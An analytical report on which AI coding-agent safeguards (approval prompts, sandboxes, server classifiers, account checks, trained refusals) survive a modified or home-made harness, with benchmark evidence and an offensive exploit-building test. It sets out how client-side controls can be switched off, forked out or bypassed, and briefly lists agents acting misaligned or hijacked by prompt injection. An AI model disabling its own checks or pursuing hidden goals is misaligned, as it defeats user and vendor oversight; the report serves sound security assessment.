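# Which vendor safeguards survive a modified or home-made agent harness

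## What a harness does and where safeguards can sit

An AI agent combines a language model with an ordinary computer program, called a harness or scaffold, that sends the model prompts, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, each come with a harness that runs on the user's own computer, while the model runs on the company's servers. The user can therefore change the harness or write another. Vendors have placed safety controls in the harness, on their servers, in their account systems and in the model itself, so anyone judging those controls needs to know which of them depend on a program the user can replace.

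### From text to action

A language model completes text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Chat works the same way. Software lays out the conversation as a script with the assistant's next line left blank, and the model fills it in. The model keeps no memory of the exchange, so when the user replies, the software sends the whole script again with the new line at the end.

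Tools need only one more step. In Willison's example, the script begins by telling the model to request the weather by ending its turn with a line in a certain format that names a function and a city. When the user asks about San Francisco, the model writes that line, which is still only text. The harness detects the line, looks up the weather, adds the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the script and sends everything back to the model. The model can then complete the script with a sentence about the weather, without contacting a weather service itself. Replacing the weather function with one that runs any terminal command produces a coding agent.

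A tool call is the model's structured request. In Anthropic's format, it contains an identifier, a tool name and an input, and the harness uses the identifier to match each result to its request (Anthropic, *Handle tool calls*). Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the model and the developer's application, under which the model "never runs anything on its own".

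The agent loop is the repeated cycle of model call, tool call and returned result:

1. The harness sends the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs them.
4. The harness sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's reply and the results.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool, or stops for some other reason, such as a refusal or a length limit.

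Willison puts a simple version at a few dozen lines of code, and adds that a good one takes a great deal more work. (The next section looks at mini-SWE-agent, a working agent in about 100 lines.)

Anthropic runs its web search and hosted code execution tools on its own servers when a developer switches them on, and the developer's program only reads the results. But software on the user's side always carries out shell commands and file edits on the user's machine. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for these shell and file-editing tools, trains its models on them, and reports that the models call them more reliably than custom equivalents. Because the definitions are public, a home-made harness can offer them too.

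### One request, there and back

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through OpenAI's harness in enough detail to show who controls what. When a user asks for, say, an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the harness first assembles a package on the user's machine. The package contains general instructions for the model, a list of tools, a message describing the sandbox and the rules for asking permission, a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request. The sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. The harness then sends the package to OpenAI's server, normally with a credential that ties the request to an account.

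The server turns the package into the model's prompt. It puts the system message, the tools and the instructions first and decides their order, but it writes only the system message. The client supplies the tools and the instructions. The model then generates a reply, such as a tool call to print the README, and the server streams it back. The harness runs the command, appends the output and sends a longer request. Codex resends the conversation each time instead of relying on the server to store it.

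A safety prompt is text that a harness adds to tell the model to refuse harmful work. The client chooses whether to send this text to the server, so a different client can leave it out. The harness and the model can also be used separately. Codex users can point the harness at any server that supports the same interface, including one that runs another developer's model, and other developers can build their own agent loops that use OpenAI's server.

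### Four places for a safeguard

A client-side safeguard runs on the user's machine, inside the harness, and fits naturally between a tool call and its execution. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists the checks a harness can make there: whether the tool is known, whether the arguments are valid, whether the action needs the user's approval, and whether the file lies inside the project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two safeguards in Codex, a sandbox that by default blocks network access and confines writing to the current project, and an approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask a person. The operating system enforces the sandbox, but the harness has to request it, so a modified harness could leave it out. Users can loosen either control, and a documented launch option removes both. An employer's administrator can set requirements that override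 an employee's own settings, but that helps only where the employee has to use the employer's copy of Codex.

Server-side safeguards run on the vendor's computers and apply to every request, whatever program sent it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring of traffic to the company's most cyber-capable models. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the system can also reject a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through the answer. Server-side safeguards usually use a safety classifier, a separate model that inspects requests or answers and can block them or send them to a weaker model. The section on Claude Fable 5 covers the classifier's design. Only the vendor can change these controls. The vendor sees every tool call because its own model wrote it, but it sees what happened next on the user's machine only through the results that the harness sends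 back.

The third place for safeguards is the account, where the vendor controls who may use a model through identity checks, usage review and bans. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, or just one person if the organisation labels its end users separately. For advanced security work, OpenAI also runs a reviewed access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which approves a person or organisation for a specific model and product. Entering the model's name in a request does not grant access. The vendor sets the terms, and users can apply for access or appeal decisions.

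The last place a safeguard can sit is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. A safeguard there is a trained disposition, such as refusing to write malware, and it is present wherever the model runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats trained refusal as one layer and classifiers as a further layer on top, and it tests refusal with the production safeguards off. Only the vendor can retrain weights that stay on its servers, but anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. A harness can also affect how often a model refuses without changing the weights, because the disposition responds to the text in front of the model, and the client chooses most of that text.

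The four kinds of safeguard interact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, as one of Astra's safeguards, accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. In this case, an account-level judgement changes how a weight-level safeguard behaves.

Some controls are hard to classify as client-side or server-side. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier has replaced most approval prompts on several subscription plans since August 2026. It judges risky tool calls before the harness runs them. This is a client-side control, although the classifier is a model and so looks like a server-side safeguard, because the harness sends it the action and enforces its decision, and users can switch to another mode. Conversely, the sandbox in the cloud version of Codex is on the vendor's side, because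 the agent's commands run in containers that OpenAI manages, which someone who edits a local program can't reach.

### Protection for the user and protection from the user

Approval prompts and sandboxes exist mainly to protect the user from the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and delete something without the user's permission. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Instructions planted in a file or web page may hijack it (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The list does not include a malicious user. In all four cases, the control checks the agent's actions against what the user wants.

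OpenAI's equivalent for Codex makes the same assumption. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that reviews actions at the edge of the sandbox and tries to block serious harm "to the user or organization". The reviewer counts an explicit user request in favour of a nominally risky action. This is sensible for a tool that guards against actions the user didn't expect, but it means the control relies on the user's authorisation even when the user wants the agent to attack somebody else's server. An ordinary approval prompt has the same weakness, because that user would approve the attack.

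As a partial exception, both companies have added categories of action that the reviewer should deny even when the user wants them. OpenAI lists critical-risk actions, and Anthropic includes sending code or secrets somewhere external. These categories come closer to restraining the user, but Anthropic explains that a user who wants such an action can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The denial therefore restrains only the agent, and the user can still do everything he could before installing it.

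Protecting other people from a malicious user is a separate job, and an old rule in software security is to enforce that kind of protection on the server. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that relies on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server. An attacker can remove the protection by modifying the client, so MITRE recommends repeating on the server any security check that the client performs. MITRE still sees some value in client checks, because input that a genuine client would have rejected is a hint that someone is tampering. An approval prompt doesn't have this weakness as long as it protects the person at the keyboard, but it does, at least in spirit, once a vendor or an assessor counts it as protection for third parties. OpenAI's documentation lists tool review and Codex's sandboxing separately from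 the cybersecurity safeguards on its API, the interface through which programs reach its models.

A safeguard's location does not determine its purpose. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a vendor-side control that checks for misbehaviour by the agent itself. It runs in parallel with the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the request does not undo the action.

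### Who attacks, and by what route

The cases ahead involve four kinds of adversary. A novice can install a program and follow instructions but does not write code. OpenAI also uses the word "novice" in its thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which distinguish meaningful help for novices from uplift for experts. A competent programmer can read an open-source harness, change it or write a small one, but has no special training in attacks. A criminal group has money, several people and no scruples about how it gets accounts. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects such groups to adopt whatever tools are available. A state has specialists, its own computing hardware and time.

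Programming skill matters most for getting around safeguards in the harness, though even a novice can use the off switches that vendors document. A programmer who can write the agent loop can leave out an approval prompt without a state's help. The extra resources of a criminal group or a state help against the other safeguards, because these attackers can lose more accounts, make more attempts to get past a classifier, and use more hardware to run and retrain a model.

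These adversaries can reach a model in three ways, each of which leaves different safeguards in place. They can open a paid account under a real or false name. They can use stolen access, such as someone else's password or API key (the secret string that authorises a program's requests). Or they can download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

| Route | Client-side | Server-side | Account-level | Weight-level |
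|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account | Attacker's choice | Present | Checks the attacker | Present |
| Stolen access | Attacker's choice | Present | Checks the victim | Present |
| Downloaded weights | Attacker's choice | Absent | Absent | Present until someone retrains the model |

"Present" means only that the control is in the path. A classifier can miss things and a trained refusal can give way.

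Stolen access is the most unusual of the three because the thief inherits the victim's reputation with the vendor and any special approvals. Vendors can limit this advantage. OpenAI, for example, requires customers of its GPT-6 Cyber model to register the network addresses they will call from, which should make a stolen key much less useful from any other address.

It is unclear how much capability an attacker gives up by using downloaded weights. Raschka suspected that GLM-5, a leading open-weight model when he wrote, would perform about as well as GPT-5.4 in Codex if it were put in a similar harness, though he called this speculative. An attacker who lacks the hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but would then need an account again and be subject to whatever checks the host chooses to run on its server.

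## A working agent in about 100 lines: mini-SWE-agent

mini-SWE-agent is an open-source coding agent from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from open-source software. The agent itself takes up some 100 lines of Python. The SWE-agent project, which publishes it, counts "a bit more" for the parts that contact the model, run the commands and start the program. This is close to the least anyone needs for a useful agent, so its scores give a rough idea of how much ability a user loses by giving up a vendor's harness along with the controls in it.

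### One tool, separate commands, a growing history

The model has a single tool, the shell, which is a text interface for running other programs. Claude Code adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, but the model can do all of this with ordinary shell commands. mini-SWE-agent doesn't need the vendors' tool-call formats either. As Gulati explained in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), it can read the model's reply as plain text and pick out the command, so it works with practically any model.

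Each command runs in a new process, so if the model moves to another folder, the next command still starts in the original one. Changes to files persist. The developers like this arrangement because there is no long-running shell session to break. It also makes sandboxing easy, since a user can replace the function that runs commands directly with one that runs them inside a container. The person running the agent decides whether to use a sandbox.

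mini-SWE-agent never trims or summarises the conversation it resends, so the saved record of a run is exactly what the model saw, but the conversation keeps growing. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI documents its own tests, token use in this kind of loop grows with the square of the number of model calls. A long enough run will also overflow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once.

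In pseudocode, the whole agent is roughly this:

```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat until the model is finished or a limit is reached:
    reply   = ask_model(history)
    command = find_shell_command(reply)
    output  = run_in_new_process(command)
    history = history + [reply, output]
```

An approval check would go just before the line that runs the command.

Suppose a user reports that a small statistics program crashes when someone gives it an empty list. A run might go like this:

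1. The model asks for a search of the project for the word "average". The harness runs the search and returns one line, which places the function in a file called `stats.py`.
2. The model asks to print that file. The output shows a function that divides a total by the number of items, which fails when there are no items.
3. The model writes a command that edits the file, so that the function returns an empty result for an empty list. The command prints nothing, and the harness returns the blank output.
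4. The model runs the project's tests, plus a new check with an empty list. The output shows that they all pass.
5. The model replies that it has finished, and the loop ends.

The first request contained two messages, the instructions and the task. Each completed turn added two more, so the fifth request contained ten. The model searched, diagnosed, edited and tested, while the harness only ran commands and copied text. The loop would look the same if the user had asked for something harmful, because nothing in it depends on what the commands are for.

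### From special tools to none

The same team's first agent, SWE-agent, gave the model an elaborate, purpose-built interface for looking through a project and editing it. It solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench benchmark in March 2024, according to SWE-bench's timeline. In July 2025 the 100-line version, using Claude Sonnet 4, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers. Its developers compared that with about 70% for more elaborate agents. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress exactly, but a much simpler harness can hardly explain the improvement.

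The developers' explanation is that models have improved and no longer need most of the special tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence. With the file-editing tools removed from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its usual score on 45 hard problems. Removing only the shell made just as little difference.

Results with smaller models are more mixed. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested mini-SWE-agent and its more elaborate predecessor, SWE-agent, on the same 100 tasks with three open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, mini-SWE-agent solved 57 tasks and SWE-agent solved 22. With GLM-4.7-Flash they were about level, at 49 and 51. With Devstral-Small, mini-SWE-agent solved 22 and SWE-agent solved 31.

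mini-SWE-agent's scores have kept rising as new models come out. The SWE-agent project reported 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, and the benchmark's website now uses mini-SWE-agent for its default view of that test. Willison noted a limit of that leaderboard, which is that every model gets the same system prompt, so it compares models and can't show how good a harness is.

More recent scores are far higher. Liu and Han measured 93.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent on 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set that excludes the 45 hardest. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repairs a harder benchmark, reports 97.5% for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 94.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both in mini-SWE-agent, and 99.4% for the top entry, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi scored 88.2%, Gemini 58.8% and Claude 98.0%. These gaps can't be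 attributed to the harness because the entries use different models.

The older scores need some caution. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and has estimated that 5 to 10% of its tasks contain errors. Agents with internet access can also look up the published fix. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents did this in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. Dan and colleagues also blocked all connections except to the model.

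### The claim about DeepSWE

According to the project's page, mini-SWE-agent "beats Claude Code and Codex on DeepSWE". DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 programming tasks that the data company Datacurve commissioned from scratch, so that there are no published solutions to copy. Such a result would be striking if a 100-line program had in fact beaten both vendors' products.

Datacurve states in the benchmark's description, hosted on Harbor, that all leaderboard scores came from mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, also lists mini-SWE-agent as the harness for every current entry. The leaderboard includes Claude and GPT models, but it has no results for them running in Claude Code or Codex.

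Datacurve has made a weaker comparison. AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk by Datacurve's James Shi, reports that mini-SWE-agent performed about as well as the vendors' harnesses in a pilot of ten tasks, all from a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Solving one more or one fewer task would change a score by ten points, and the write-up warns against concluding that harnesses are interchangeable. This very small check suggests that mini-SWE-agent is comparable to the vendors' harnesses, but doesn't show that it beats them.

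### How much the harness matters

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product with a fuller set of tools. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, because the same set-up can solve a task one day and fail it the next.

Repeating the runs was important because two runs of an identical set-up typically disagreed on about 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Changing the harness also altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, while changing the model altered 26%. On the larger set, Claude Code scored on average 0.2 percentage points above mini-SWE-agent across four models, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points below to 1.2 above.

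The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is the most relevant to vendor controls because Anthropic makes both the model and one of the harnesses, Claude Code. Claude Code scored 95.1%, OpenCode 93.4% and mini-SWE-agent 93.1%. Claude Code's lead of about two points was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode 38 in one run each. An attempt at one of these tasks cost about 40 cents with any of the three harnesses.

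The harnesses did change token use, though not always in the expected direction. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and its history kept growing. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model and found that scores did not improve significantly while token use nearly doubled.

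METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's own harnesses, including ReAct, a very simple loop much like mini-SWE-agent's. When METR resampled its Claude Opus 4.5 results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage.

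In METR's other comparison, which used GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Triframe, one agent advises, several propose actions in parallel and others rate the proposals. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with long prompts and a better file editor. So although the vendor's product lost, the result leans towards the more complicated design.

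METR also gave reasons its test might be unfair to the vendors. Both products normally have a person checking in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work with an offer to a user who wasn't there. A GPT-5 variant trained for Codex might have done better. METR suspected that Claude Code had run short of tokens, but giving it four times as many barely changed the result.

*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, by imec, a research centre that tests AI hardware and software, compares Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi on 64 tasks with two models. Every combination solved between 28 and 33 tasks, though with one model Claude Code and Pi cost about twice as much to run as Codex. The results make Pi look slightly better than it was, because imec left out runs in which Pi's agents got stuck repeating themselves for hours.

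*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on longer work, with chains of successive requests on the same project. Four models tried 58 chains in Codex, OpenHands and Pi, and got the same verdict as in mini-SWE-agent on 67 to 90% of them. The 67% figure could reflect a real harness effect, but some of the disagreement is probably noise, since even reruns of Liu and Han's unchanged set-ups gave different verdicts on 13% of hard tasks.

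### Where a richer harness helps

The harness may still matter. The table shows mini-SWE-agent's score next to the best score from any other harness in the same test.

| Study | Model | Tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Best other harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 93.1% | 95.1% (Claude Code) |
| Liu and Han | Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 79.3% | 78.2% (Claude Code) |
| Liu and Han | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 hardest | 46% (two runs) | 60% (OpenCode, two runs) |
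| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 100 | 57% | 63% (OpenHands) |
| Zhao and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | 100 | 49% | 51% (OpenCode, SWE-agent) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Devstral-Small | 100 | 22% | 54% (OpenHands) |

Devstral-Small is the clearest case of a model doing worse in the simple harness. It is a small model, and its developers built it together with the makers of OpenHands, so it may have learned habits that suit that harness. This fits research cited by Liu and Han, in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Weakness alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because GLM-4.7-Flash did almost as well in mini-SWE-agent as in any other harness.

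OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks was consistent across both runs, but on the larger set the same two harnesses were less than two points apart with that model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it stopped when a reply hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

Unlike Claude Code and OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten the history when it gets too long, which is a weakness on long tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts at the hardest tasks ended because the conversation no longer fitted in the model's context window, compared with at most one in the other harnesses. The other harnesses also failed most of those tasks, so the overflow prevented fewer than 11 solutions.

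Managing the context window clearly helps when the window is very small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. The first kept the full conversation, while the second shortened old results as the window filled and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same changes helped three other models without retuning. A window that small is unusual for a leading commercial model but realistic for someone running a model on modest hardware.

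Some of the largest reported harness effects are harder to interpret. *Position* (2026), a paper on what coding benchmarks miss, cites leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a terminal, that differ by 20 points or more between harnesses, but these are separate entries and not a controlled experiment. Liu and Han also discuss a study in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. In that study, a single harness scored 19.1% with a bare-bones connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a poor connection can lower scores more than a simple design does.

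Zhao and colleagues found an even wider spread, 44 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next, but mini-SWE-agent was near the top. AutoCodeRover, a more structured system that takes the model through fixed phases, was at the bottom, though they ran it without its regression-test phase. Epoch AI's scores with its own simple loop rose significantly in February 2026, after it upgraded the harness, the test environment and the token limits together. Basic engineering affects scores, so a first attempt at a loop may well do worse than mini-SWE-agent.

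There is little evidence on teams of agents. The closest here is Triframe's lead over Codex, but Triframe's agents choose one action at a time. These comparisons don't test dozens of agents dividing up a large job over several days, where a harness would have to assign work and merge results. It would be surprising if a bare loop did as well on that kind of job.

We can therefore infer that harness quality matters little when a strong model with a large context window works on programming tasks that would take a skilled person up to a few hours. The inference is shaky outside those conditions. Even where harness quality does matter, client-side safeguards add little, because an attacker who needs a richer harness can build on OpenHands or OpenCode, which are also open source, instead of using the vendor's program.

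### A uniform harness in offensive work: ExploitBench

A model that is good at fixing bugs may not be good at attacking software. Anthropic reports a more direct test of attacking ability in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The test, ExploitBench by Lee and Brumley, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw).

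ExploitBench breaks this work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash up to running any code the attacker chooses. Automatic checks determine which steps the model has completed. V8's usual defences stay on, and the checks repeat each test with a different memory layout so the model can't pass by hard-coding a leaked address.

Anthropic used the static harness that comes with the benchmark for use with every model, not Claude Code. It ran each vulnerability five times in each of two modes, for 410 runs, each limited to 300 turns. In the plain mode, the model made one uninterrupted attempt. In the other mode, if the model stopped early without full success, the harness inserted a message telling it to keep trying.

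Mythos 5.1 reached full code execution in 222 of the 410 runs (54%) across both modes. On average, it completed 11.80 of the 16 steps in the plain mode and 12.61 with the prompt to continue. The prompt therefore raised the average by about 7%, and adding it to a harness takes only one more condition and a stock message in the loop.

The result shows that serious offensive ability doesn't depend on a vendor's client, but not what an ordinary customer can get. Anthropic turned off all safeguards for the test, whereas its servers block cyber requests to the public version of the model, Fable 5.1. The model also started from a known flaw and its fix, so the test measures how well it builds exploits, not how well it finds new vulnerabilities.

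### The skill and time it takes

Judging by published tutorials, writing an agent loop takes an afternoon at most. In *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python*, Bowne-Anderson builds one with four tools, which read, write and edit files and run shell commands. He quotes another developer, Ivan Leo, who puts the time at 30 minutes. Eric's agent in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2026) takes about 200 lines and has tools to read, list and edit files but no shell. Both tutorials print or link to all the code. To follow them, a reader needs some Python and an account with a model vendor.

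Thirty minutes is one developer's estimate, and neither tutorial gives measured times. The estimate is believable for the competent programmer described in the previous section. A novice would probably take longer but doesn't really need to write a loop, because mini-SWE-agent is free and can be installed and started with a single command.

The estimate covers only a working demonstration. Bowne-Anderson's agent has no limit on tokens, no way to save a session and no system prompt. Eric says products such as Claude Code add better error handling and smarter management of long conversations, among other things. These gaps affect reliability, and filling them could take far longer than writing the loop.

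The tutorials also leave out client-side safeguards, so someone who follows either one to the end has a working agent without any. Bowne-Anderson lists safety guardrails among the missing parts, warns that the shell tool could delete everything on the user's disk, and advises readers to run the agent in a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine. Eric mentions approval for destructive operations only as a feature of production tools.

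## Approval and sandbox controls in Codex CLI and OpenHands

Codex CLI and OpenHands are full-sized harnesses with the approval and sandbox controls that the short tutorials lack. Codex CLI, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the terminal version of Codex. OpenHands is a community project with hundreds of contributors, and it works with models from more than 100 providers. Both are open source, so a user could edit the controls out, but this is rarely necessary because both programs let the user choose how strict the controls are, and their documentation describes how to switch them off.

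### How Codex divides the work

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do (the sandbox) and when the agent must ask for approval (the approval policy). OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common choices for each. In a read-only sandbox, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. A workspace-write sandbox also lets it edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. Full access removes the limits on files and the network. The approval policy can make the agent ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when a command needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask.

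Users can combine the two settings freely. For example, an automated job that only inspects code can use the read-only sandbox and never ask for approval, since nobody is there to answer. When Codex starts in a folder under version control (a system such as Git that keeps earlier versions of files), it recommends workspace-write with prompts for any action outside the sandbox. In other folders it recommends read-only, presumably because a bad edit would be harder to undo.

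The sandbox uses different mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows, but on all three its limits also cover any programs that a command starts. A single test or build command may start dozens of programs, which a check of the command's text would miss.

According to OpenAI, Codex keeps a few folders read-only even inside the project, including the one with Git's records and one that holds Codex's own settings. The agent can therefore rewrite the user's code but can't loosen its own rules. The user can still change those settings in any text editor.

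### Two commands in one session

Suppose someone runs Codex in a Git folder with the recommended settings and asks it to fix a bug in a web application. The model edits a file and issues a command to run the project's tests. The harness runs them inside the sandbox, where they read the project and write temporary files, which the sandbox allows. The harness then sends the output back to the model, and the user never sees an approval prompt.

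The output shows that the fix needs a library that isn't installed. Downloading it requires the network, which the sandbox blocks, so Codex asks the user for permission to run the installer outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the harness runs the command without the usual limits; otherwise, the model has to find another way to fix the bug. The user can also write a rule that lets Codex run commands with a particular beginning without asking.

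The prompt shows the installer command but not everything the installer will do. Package installers can run scripts that the library's author wrote, and here those scripts would also run outside the sandbox. The user needs to know something about the library to answer the prompt well.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found that Codex also supports hooks. These are small programs, supplied by the user or an employer, that can block an action before it happens.

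They also found that an operating-system sandbox takes thousands of lines of code and that several large harnesses don't have one. OpenCode mostly relies on permission rules. Pi's developers left a sandbox out, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Only developers who want a sandbox's protection need to do the work of building one.

### OpenHands: container, risk rating and confirmation

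OpenHands splits the same job among a container that limits the damage an action can do, an analyzer that rates the action's risk, and a confirmation policy that determines whether the user must approve it. A developer can replace any of them without rewriting the others.

The first version of OpenHands ran every tool call in a container. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) explains why the developers dropped this design. The agent and its container were separate processes, so one could crash while the other kept running, which corrupted the session. On shared systems, one user's heavy task could crash other people's agents. Developers who wanted to run tools directly on their own machines had to build workarounds that duplicated existing code.

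By default, the second version of the toolkit runs the agent and its tools together on the user's machine without a container, which is now optional. Wang and colleagues state the principle as "Sandboxing should be opt-in, not universal." In a 15-day comparison on live deployments, the new version had 61% fewer failures caused by the system itself, though the optional container was only one of many changes. The developers wanted reliability and flexibility rather than a less restricted agent.

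The analyzer rates each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk. With the standard analyzer, the model that proposes an action also rates it, by filling in an extra field in the tool call. This needs no second model call, but the check then relies on the judgement of the model it is meant to restrain. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* acknowledges that someone can manipulate the model. One of its demonstrations tries to trigger a warning about a harmless command by asking the model to mark it as high risk.

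OpenHands also offers analyzers that don't use a model. One looks for known dangerous patterns, such as a command that deletes everything in a folder. Another looks for dangerous combinations, such as downloading a file and immediately running it. A developer can combine several analyzers, and OpenHands then uses the highest risk rating. Barbaste and colleagues found that if one of them breaks, OpenHands treats the action as high risk.

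The confirmation policy then determines whether the agent pauses. OpenHands supplies three policies: always ask, never ask, and ask only about risky actions. The third normally asks about actions whose risk is rated high or unknown, according to OpenHands, and developers can lower the threshold. Developers have to configure the analyzer and the policy separately, because adding an analyzer doesn't change when OpenHands asks.

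Suppose the agent tries to delete a folder to clear out old build files, but the folder also contains photographs. The model rates the action as medium risk, but the pattern analyzer rates it high, so OpenHands pauses and shows the user the command. The user rejects it and mentions the photographs. OpenHands passes this explanation to the model, which can then delete only the build files. If the user had approved the command by mistake, a container would have protected everything outside it except folders the user had shared with it.

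### What the licences allow

On the day Codex CLI was released, Willison (2025) noted in *openai/codex* that it had an Apache 2.0 licence, unlike Claude Code, which was not open source. Brethof AI's *Codex CLI review* found the same licence in October 2026. The OpenHands toolkit has an MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, change, share and sell the software without publishing their changes. The MIT licence requires anyone who shares the software to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark any files they changed, and it grants no right to the original product's trademarks.

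The licences for Codex CLI and OpenHands both let anyone publish a modified version without approval prompts or a sandbox. But these licences cover only the harness, so a modified copy of Codex that uses OpenAI's models is still subject to OpenAI's terms of use and server-side safeguards.

### Skill and time

A user can turn off Codex's controls in seconds without programming. The Codex app offers full access in a menu, and the terminal version has a command for changing modes during a session. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes the sandbox's boundaries as "limits you control". OpenAI advises against full access in general, but recommends it when Codex is running in a container that the user trusts to confine it. Removing the option would therefore inconvenience customers who use it legitimately.

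Many of Claude Code's users have switched off its approval prompts in similar ways. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. It also found that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Most were probably just tired of interruptions.

Users can also fork Codex. *Codex主管Tibo*, 龙's Chinese account of a podcast interview, reports why Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, lets it work with other companies' models. He said that otherwise anyone could fork the program and add ten lines of code, and users would move to the fork.

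The same reasoning applies to a compulsory approval prompt. The ten-line figure was an offhand estimate for a different change, and Codex is a large program, so a competent programmer might need longer to find the right place to edit than to make the edit. But only one person has to do this, because a novice can install the fork once it is published.

Hermes, another open-source harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied, blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole disk, even when the user has turned off its other checks. It also fixes the on/off setting for those checks at startup, so a hijacked agent can't change it later. These measures protect a careless user well, but a determined user can delete the list from the source code.

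### Settings an employer can lock

Users benefit from editing the harness mainly when an employer has locked the settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which employees can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Requirements can forbid full access, the never-ask policy, and particular commands. They can also stop the agent from reading files that contain secrets and limit which websites and outside tools it can reach. If an employee chooses a forbidden setting, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the employee.

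OpenAI uses these requirements for its own staff. Codex must run inside the sandbox, where it can reach expected network destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

An employer can deliver the requirements through Codex's online service when employees sign in with a business account, or install them on each computer. OpenAI describes the online method as best-effort, so an employer that depends on the requirements has good reason to install them on its computers as well.

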